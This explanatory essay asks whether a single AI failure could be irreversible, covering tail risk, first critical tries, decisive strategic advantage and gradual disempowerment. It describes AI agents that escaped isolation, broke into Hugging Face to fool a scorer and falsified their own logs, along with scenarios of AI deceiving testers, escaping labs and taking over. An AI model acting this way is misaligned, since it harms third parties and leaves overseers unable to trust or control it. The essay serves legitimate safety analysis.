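# Whether a single AI safety failure could be the last: tail risk, irreversibility and the standard of safety for deployment

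## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One of its oldest arguments is about failures that nobody could correct afterwards. People make most technologies safe by correcting them after they go on sale. When a fault hurts someone, manufacturers, courts and governments respond with a redesign, a recall or a new rule. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this a just-in-time strategy. He says it has handled the early problems of thousands of innovations but has struggled with asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change. The worry about powerful AI is that one failure could kill the people who would correct it, or take away their power to do so.

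The general worry is older than modern AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity might end, Bostrom (2002) wrote that against such threats there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". His list included a badly programmed superintelligence.

### The six steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI failures might leave nobody able to correct them.
2. The probability of such a failure is not negligible.
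3. That probability accumulates over deployments, so a risk that looks small for one model can grow large over many.
4. Neither trial and error nor ordinary testing can show that the probability is low enough.
5. Powerful AI therefore needs a reliability far above that of ordinary products.
6. Development should therefore wait for a scientific consensus on safety.

A reader may accept one step of the argument and reject the next, and well-informed people differ on where they stop agreeing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no agreement even on the first steps. Some experts think it plausible that humanity could lose control of AI and die out. Others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Someone in the second group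 can accept that an uncorrectable failure is conceivable and still think it too unlikely to deserve much attention.

At the other extreme, "not negligible" is a wild understatement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has pressed the argument longer than almost anyone, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would gladly take a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the position statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. (Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer whom MIRI quotes, has offered both 10 per cent over twenty years and more than 50 per cent.)

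The debate over publishing AI models offers a concrete example of the claim about accumulation. Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing models. Bengio and colleagues point out that these small additions can add up to a large risk even when each one looks acceptable.

Much of the fiercest disagreement is about what people can learn from testing and trial and error. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom a reader quotes beneath Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. One is that people must succeed on the first critical try, a deployment in which a serious enough failure would be irreversible for humanity. The other is that they can learn nothing useful before that try. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker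 systems. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) also treats the two claims as separable. If lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, developers face a hard but familiar kind of engineering problem, and the case for waiting is much weaker.

The step from high reliability to scientific consensus is a different kind of leap, because a demanding standard does not settle who should judge whether a system meets it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. The consensus requirement comes from campaigns such as the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025. The earlier steps of the argument are about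 deploying AI, but the conclusion would also delay developing it, which makes sense only if a model can do irreparable damage before anyone intends to deploy it.

### Tail risk and expected loss

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range, at the thin end of a probability distribution. The simplest way to combine probability and severity into one number is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected loss. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, defines AI risk this way, as the expected magnitude of the harm that a system's behaviour causes.

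Expected loss can leave out what matters about a tail risk. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person, so its expected loss is 1/100 × 1, or 0.01 deaths. Another has a 1 in a million chance of killing 10,000 people, so its expected loss is 1/1,000,000 × 10,000, which is also 0.01 deaths. If people take each risk a thousand times, the first will kill about ten of them, one at a time, and investigators can learn from each death. The second has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody, so its record will nearly always look safer than the first's, but it also has a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of killing at least 10,000 people with no earlier accident to warn anyone.

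Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" for this reason. They proposed that a risk analysis should answer what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. The analyst lists the scenarios from mildest to worst, adds up their probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the totals. For any level of damage, the resulting curve gives the chance of suffering at least that much. Expected loss is the mean of the curve and leaves out its shape, including the tail. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes.

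Statisticians call a loss distribution heavy-tailed when rare, severe events dominate the expected loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, warns that losses from these agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control the extremes. This matters to insurers because two portfolios with the same expected loss can need very different reserves if one has a heavier tail. If the tail is heavy enough, spreading the risk over many policies stops working, because one claim can exceed all the others combined.

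With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 800 billion chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 0.01 deaths, the same as a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person. Yet after one death, or 10,000, survivors can find the cause and change the design. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He believed the difference between the two wars is much greater, because killing the last one per cent ends all future human history. That judgement depends on how much future lives count, which philosophers dispute. The argument about AI requires only that nobody would be left after extinction to learn from the mistake.

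It is hard to see where a figure like "1 in a million" could come from when the event has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and use "probability" for a degree of belief. They calibrate degrees of belief with a lottery, in which a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower out of 1,000. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are probabilities in this sense. They express someone's state of knowledge and should change with new evidence. Kaplan and Garrick also advise adding a category for scenarios nobody has thought of and assigning it a probability. For a technology as new as advanced AI, that category may hold a good part of the risk.

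### Catastrophic, irreversible and existential

Writers on AI risk often use these three words interchangeably. A catastrophe is defined by its scale, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A deep enough worldwide financial crisis can reach that scale, but economies recover and governments rewrite the rules for banks. Bostrom counts even major global recessions as "endurable" risks, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons, though he calls such a war horrible.

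A failure is irreversible if people can no longer correct its cause or recover what was lost. An action can be impossible to undo without being a disaster. The standard example is publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues explain that once a developer has put the weights on the internet, hosting sites can take down their copies, but nobody can recall those that people have stored or posted elsewhere. If the model is too weak to be dangerous, its release may never hurt anyone.

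Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His example from AI is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a machine for solving it, killing the person who asked. An existential disaster is both catastrophic and irreversible. The definition also covers a future in which people survive but their prospects are permanently ruined.

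The six steps concern failures that are both severe and irreversible for humanity as a whole. Establishing them requires evidence of both severity and irreversibility.

### Misalignment and superintelligence

An AI system is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without improving the answers. Second, a model may learn the wrong thing from sound training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

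Developers cannot simply inspect a model for such faults. Touzet and colleagues write that an optimisation procedure fits billions or trillions of values to data, and that the resulting model has no blueprint of the kind engineers have for a reactor or an aircraft. The claim that ordinary testing falls short rests partly on this.

Misuse, as well as misalignment, could lead to an irreversible failure. Nielsen thinks the debate focuses too much on AI escaping human control. His example is a doomsday cult that asks an obedient system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. In his view, the danger lies in the power such systems give, whoever holds it.

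Superintelligence means AI that substantially outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task. MIRI defines it more broadly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Because MIRI's definition includes military superiority, a superintelligence that turned against people could defeat them almost by definition. Anyone making the argument with the narrower definition still has to show how better thinking would lead to control over the physical world.

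### Where a failure can occur

In this argument, "deployment" means any use of an AI model outside a contained test, including use inside the company that built it. The argument needs this definition, which is broader than the everyday sense of launching a product. Legal definitions may be broadening too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly mention internal use.

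Before deploying a model, developers train it on vast amounts of data for weeks or months, then refine it with examples and rewards, testing as they go. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can stop the run and delete the result. But some training and testing lets the model take actions, and safety then depends on containment. Containment can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated the incident the following month.

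Internal use usually comes next. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, on especially sensitive tasks such as AI research and possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They worry that a model with hidden aims could help build its successors. The company can still switch such a model off if someone notices the problem. Outsiders are badly placed to help because, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues, policymakers and the public see too little of this activity to measure its risks or govern them.

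In a public release, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can repair every copy at once or withdraw access, though neither step reverses what users have already done with the model. How much harm a fault can do depends on the setting. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it is allowed to do. The same flaw could do far more harm in a model that runs a power grid's software than in one that answers customer complaints.

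A developer that openly releases a model's weights can no longer repair or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Users can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that lag persists, abilities that a company can withdraw today will be available within about a year in open models, which cannot be withdrawn.

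AI progress in 2026 has made all this a practical matter. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents reliably finished some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length of time agents can work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and even at that pace it would have more than doubled again by December. AI companies are also among the heaviest users of their own products. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI when Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes developers in 2026 as relying more and more on highly capable models for engineering and AI research. When Bostrom wrote in 2002, nobody had a system the argument could apply to. Companies now use their strongest models to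 build the next ones, and each time someone has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

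## Could one failure remove the chance to try again?

Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that one failure could remove the chance to try again. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people have to align AI on the first critical try. He thought that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a century which ideas succeed. Readers spent the next four years disputing what he meant. In 2026 he answered them in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with three stories about projects that allowed no second attempt.

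### Two space probes and a line of forts

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected something to go wrong eventually, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody on Earth could reach the lander again. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never made Viking 1 as easy to fix as a car, because engineers could correct faults only until one hit the link itself. AI developers can monitor a model, retrain it or switch it off, but a misaligned AI might have reason to stop them from doing any of these.

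Yudkowsky's example of novelty is the Mars Observer. NASA launched it in 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the probe tried to use its engine. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. Its engineers could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they could not keep a probe weightless on Earth for eleven months. Yudkowsky grants that this knowledge got the mission very close to success, but it was still the first flight of that particular machine.

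The third story is about ruin. Yudkowsky uses the fall of France to answer people who say that AI development consists of many small, recoverable steps. In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. Planners left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to need at least three days to get through it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. France could lose any one skirmish and fight on, but it could still lose the war. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but its founders usually get one chance at the company.

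One reader of the essay restated all three cases in terms of control theory. A project is lost once it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Viking's engineers lost their means of correction. The Mars Observer's condition worsened for months with no sensor to reveal it, and the French misjudged the speed of the German advance and of their own response. A superintelligence could make each of these problems worse, since it might act faster than people can, interfere with their controls and hide what it was doing.

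The stories illustrate a danger without showing how common it is. Yudkowsky picked three failures, and another reader pointed out that Germany also had a single chance in 1940 and its plan worked. Someone else corrected the history, explaining that the French built the forts to push the fighting into Belgium, and that the forts did this but the French field army then lost the battle there. A former aerospace engineer offered something closer to a failure rate. Until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, small satellites that universities often build from standard parts, either never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. That is a poor record, but about half of them were still working after their first days.

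All three losses also left people who could recover from them. NASA built more probes, and Allied armies freed France in 1944. Human extinction would leave no one to attempt a recovery.

### Learning from systems too weak to kill

Yudkowsky argues that people will have to build any theory of surviving a lethal AI "only from experiments that don't kill everyone on Earth if they fail", so they must experiment on weaker systems. But a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not defeat humanity, and its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a patient thief would also repay the ten.

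Some faults may also be absent from weaker systems. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers, which takes a certain level of ability. Researchers could try to provoke such faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they foresaw every fault that matters, reproduced each one in the right form and found fixes that still worked in the stronger system, but he doubts that anyone can do all of that. The first time an AI has a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers, that opportunity might already be dangerous.

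Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in the comments that this makes AI harder to test than any rocket, because a rocket does not try to work out whether it is on a test stand. He asked readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that engineers set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are on board. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. No matter how many tests the capsule passed, its engineers would have good reason to worry about its first crewed flight.

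### Every existential risk allows only one try

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* starts by arguing that although every existential risk is one-shot by definition, that alone is no reason to worry. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water is making a critical try at not being poisoned, since deadly water would leave no second chance. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is also a critical try, in which the researchers assume they will not set off an eruption that ends humanity. In each case, how much to worry depends on how likely the assumption is to be false.

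People sometimes get difficult things right first time, and Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Engineers usually manage it by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks much of the fear about AI comes from the belief that no such practice is available. He adds that survival may not depend on skill. Developers who cannot tell whether a model is faking good behaviour to gain power later may still be safe if training rarely produces such models, but they would have taken a frightening gamble.

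Launching a superintelligence could end the chance of further attempts, because the system might stop people from launching a safer one. A reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether an approaching asteroid would also count as one-shot, complaining that the label would add nothing if it applied to every existential risk. The most useful reply was that an asteroid sets a time limit. If a mission to deflect it fails, people can launch another as long as enough time remains.

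Kokotajlo suggested treating both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. The eleventh flight of an identical space capsule is barely a first try, even if the astronauts are new. Developers could make a dangerous deployment less of a first try by rehearsing it realistically, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup so that a mistake is survivable. He expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help build the next.

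### Four kinds of decisive advantage

An AI can end humanity's chance to try again only if it can take over. Carlsmith therefore ties the first critical try to decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower humanity if it tried. Once AI systems have this advantage, people are safe only if the systems choose not to use it. The change may be hard to spot, because a takeover attempt might or might not succeed, and the odds may simply improve with each new system. Carlsmith distinguishes four versions of this advantage.

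| Kind of advantage | What disaster requires | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single agent |
| Coordinated: a group of agents could take over by acting together | All of them try, and they manage to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and prevent them from coordinating |
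| Short-term correlated: agents acting separately could disempower humanity within a short period | Enough of them seek power at about the same time | Harder than the others, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlated: agents acting separately could disempower humanity over a long period | Enough of them seek power over that period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

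Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent a unilateral advantage, and may be able to do so by keeping power spread out and continuing to improve their defences. This could fail if one AI copied and improved itself much faster than everyone else could respond. He counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world, so one agent could be running on a million machines.

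One defence against a powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs. A company, for example, may need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker. But the more of the world's defences run on AI, the more damage the systems could do by joining forces. Carlsmith sees some ways to limit this dependence, such as AI tools that do not act as agents, technology whose workings people can check, and fields where defending is easier than attacking. He still thinks some group of AIs will probably gain a coordinated advantage eventually if development continues unabated. Yudkowsky is even more sceptical of using rival AIs as a safeguard. He expects superintelligences to strike a deal that suits all of them, and sees no reason for them to leave Earth or its sunlight to humans.

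In the correlated cases, AIs need not cooperate. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from a laboratory and spreading across servers in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have regained control before the second escape if it comes six months later, but perhaps not if it comes within days. A war or natural disaster could give many agents the same opportunity at once. The first escape could do the same if other agents saw it and decided to join what looked like the winning side.

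An advantage does no harm if no AI wants to use it. Carlsmith leaves open how hard it will be to build AIs that don't want to, so his scheme describes routes to disaster but not how likely they are. He also points out that some groups of people could already overpower the rest of their country if they all acted together. Before relying on the intentions of AI, it is fair to ask how much our safety from these groups depends on their good intentions and how much on other things.

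A reader of *Irretrievability* observed that a misaligned AI could also have only one chance, because people who catch its first attempt at a takeover may shut it down and improve their defences. This gives people an advantage against weak systems. Other readers replied that people might not notice a failed attempt, or that the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere. An attempt could also fail and still kill everyone, for example if the AI released a virus it had designed to clear its way to power, but then could not survive without people.

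### How much can people learn first?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano complained that Yudkowsky confuses having one critical try with learning nothing beforehand. But he agreed that people have to get the first critical try right, and he thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup.

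But Christiano expected developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increased, so no method would have to keep working through a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones. Researchers could study deception in models too weak to deceive them well. He also thought it very unlikely that a single AI would suddenly defeat everyone with technology nobody had seen before. He expected that before an AI could do that, slightly weaker ones would have either transformed human research or killed people in "more boring ways".

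Yet Christiano saw nothing that would force companies to use the opportunity to prepare. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product doesn't work until they do. But a company can probably build and sell valuable AI without solving alignment, and the market may reward it for doing so. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, the first critical try could go wrong even though researchers had ample opportunity to prepare for it.

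Yudkowsky replies that he never denied the value of experience. He writes of the Mars Observer that humanity "had not learned enough" from earlier probes. A reader defending him sharpened the contrast between learning something and learning enough. Pointing out that selling paintings brings in money, for example, does not answer whether sales will cover the rent. The record partly supports Yudkowsky. *AGI Ruin* states that people can "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Another reader reread the essay and judged Christiano's paraphrase only a mild exaggeration, because the rest of the essay is so gloomy about what that information is worth.

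Several readers replied that whether people will learn enough is a question of degree, and they doubted that stories about space probes could answer it. One was the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky is quoted at length in the comments. He accepts that each new level of AI ability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks work on weaker systems can change that probability substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He wrote that Yudkowsky's essay had not changed his estimate of how useful this work would be.

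Yudkowsky argues that the jump from today's AI to superintelligence is far greater than the jump from a vacuum chamber to space, and that developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood physics. The second comparison is hard to dispute. The first is somewhat weaker if development is gradual, because the jump that matters is then from the last AI that could not defeat humanity to the first one that could. That jump may be small in ability, but it could still be large in behaviour, since only the stronger system has anything to gain from an attack. One reader compared the problem to the old fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

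The comparison is a reason not to count safe steps as evidence of safety without knowing why each one makes the next safer. It does not show that AI has a similar point of ignition. Analogies do not establish how large the risk is, and people who agree on every story about Mars can still disagree about whether developers will be ready.

### Does the last failure have to be one event?

The discussion so far has assumed that an existential catastrophe would happen at a single moment. The philosopher Toby Ord made this part of his definition, describing such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as an example of the usual view and presents an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse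 from which it cannot recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens more closely, people resist, and the surveillance intensifies. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, much as the failure of one power station can overload others and spread through an electricity grid. A society weakened in this way can collapse after a shock that it would have survived if it were healthy.

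This account still includes a final event, but if that event were prevented, the next shock might do the same damage. Repair might also fall short, because people could fix each disruption well enough to carry on while becoming less able to withstand the next one. Kasirzadeh allows for such partial recoveries. The weakest part of the hypothesis is its claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from world wars and depressions, and a thought experiment cannot show that AI would do damage faster than people could repair it.

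*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose the chance to try again without a collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century, and people influence what businesses produce by spending them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Even autocracies have had to educate their people, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. A harmful ideology is less likely to last if it destroys the communities that believe in it.

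AI could weaken these ties by replacing people in most of their roles. A business that kept humans in charge would fall behind rivals that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Culture could increasingly consist of work that AI systems make and pass on to one another. These changes would reinforce each other, because companies could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI to plot against anyone.

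People would lose the tools they needed to reverse the change, much as Viking 1 lost the antenna it needed for repairs. A strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers, a boycott if the business doesn't need the customers' money, and an election if the government no longer depends on the public. In the harsher version of this outcome, AI activity outbids people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy. Not everyone would call that a catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues do, because humanity would have lost the power to choose its own future.

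The case that people could gradually lose power to AI rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, but not all of the parallels support it. Labour's share of the economy has survived a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may do the complex work as well. *Why do we need social singularity*, an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they also assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled, or governments halted it, people might have time to rebuild their influence.

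A slow process also gives people more time to notice, which is why Carlsmith considers a long-term correlated advantage easier to prevent than a short-term one. But noticing may not be enough. One reader, commenting on *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, argued that people could lose meaningful control before any AI gained a decisive advantage, and that a bad process could continue either because people are unable to stop it or because they are unwilling to. Companies and countries that fear falling behind could keep handing decisions to AI even if most of them would prefer that everybody stopped.

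Wide deployment could also become permanent in a more ordinary way, through dependence. Withdrawing electricity or the internet now would cause enormous harm, and AI may become just as hard to give up. Critics of the one-shot argument point out that this is true of many successful technologies. People may still be able to correct a technology they can't abandon. Engineers rewire buildings and governments change the rules for power companies while the electricity stays on. Dependence on AI would become an irreversible failure only if people lost the ability to make such changes, or if the systems failed together and brought down essential services.

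Carlsmith quotes Christiano on how the second possibility might happen. During a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, a few automated systems start to malfunction. Their failures expose other systems to conditions they weren't trained to handle, more systems fail, and frightened people make further mistakes. In Christiano's scenario, some systems also use the crisis to gain influence, but a society that had forgotten how to operate without AI could be in serious trouble even if none of them did.

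In these gradual cases, no single deployment has to be the critical try. Every developer could show that its own model was harmless, and the combined use of those models could still leave people without control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes a similar view of gradual loss of control, and assigns much of the work of preventing it to those who manage how society adopts AI and make sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

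## Do smaller failures teach enough in time?

Even if some future failure would leave no second chance, people may learn enough from earlier failures to prevent it. Much of the AI industry relies on this. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, under which the company would release a series of gradually stronger systems, watch what happened and adjust. This would also give governments and the public time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, it pictured human-level AI arriving in a single leap. It thought the only way to practise for that was to treat weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, in which developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

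### The case for learning from use

A developer's own testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try. Release also exposes a model to independent researchers, journalists and rivals, who have no reason to overlook its faults. A weak model's mistakes usually do little harm. A company that released nothing for years and then released one very strong model would make all its mistakes at once, with the most dangerous system it had ever built.

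The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the case from companies to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories are slow to trust a new tool with important work. They argue that an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would probably do so in minor jobs long before anyone gave it major ones. They put less faith in preventing every failure than in resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. For example, they would have defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before AI-assisted hackers find them. They also warn that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on the same few systems.

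Patient investigation of two airliner crashes taught manufacturers everywhere about metal fatigue. In January 1954 a Comet, the first model of jet airliner, broke up near Elba and killed all 35 people on board. Engineers suspected a fire and made dozens of modifications, and Comets resumed flying in March. Sixteen days later, another one broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times to simulate repeated flights, until fatigue split the metal.

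Twenty years later, a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The United States soon set up a confidential reporting system for near misses, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the regulator.

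The nuclear industry also learned a lesson late. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The incident did little harm because the reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 much the same sequence melted part of their reactor's core. US power companies then founded an institute to inspect their plants and share lessons between them. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies, where one reckless firm puts pressure on the rest to follow.

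For a failure to make later systems safer, then, several things have to go right:

1. People survive it with the means to respond.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Investigators find the true cause, as they had not when the Comet went back into service.
4. The same cause matters in the later, more dangerous system.
5. Whoever runs that system hears of the lesson and acts on it.

AI researchers use "warning shot" to mean a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. At least two incidents in the summer of 2026 may qualify.

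### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents. It had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

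The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack quickly took part. At least one refused, calling it malicious activity.

People survived this failure easily and kept control of the main model involved, which OpenAI deactivated and locked away even from its own researchers. It is less clear how soon anyone noticed the danger. Greenblatt, summarising the investigation, relays OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The public learned about the incident largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and Platformer pointed out that US law did not require the company to publish nearly this much detail. One of the main advantages of learning from public release is that customers or outside researchers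 may spot a problem first, but they could not do so here because the main model was internal.

The first explanation was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a general way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A fix that only protects the answers better would therefore do little to stop agents from trying to corrupt how they are judged.

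The investigators found this out in six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and mostly to one week of activity, and could redact non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised these conditions, and one asked for the kind of access and independence that US air-accident investigators have. Another noted that the team had used about $400,000 worth of AI to read the transcripts, most of it from a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI reading the transcripts didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious, and a second AI suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

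The records were also slightly unreliable, because agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The attempts that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, and seemed to be aimed at the scorer rather than at human investigators. Aviation accident investigators have never had to allow for such tampering, because a metal fuselage does not alter the evidence of its own fatigue.

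It is harder to say whether the incident resembles the failures people fear most, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks it does. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) compares it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. She writes that the July attack feels more than halfway from that cheating to AI taking over. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She expected the best agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models and tamper with the systems meant to catch them, until companies and governments depended on AI they no longer controlled.

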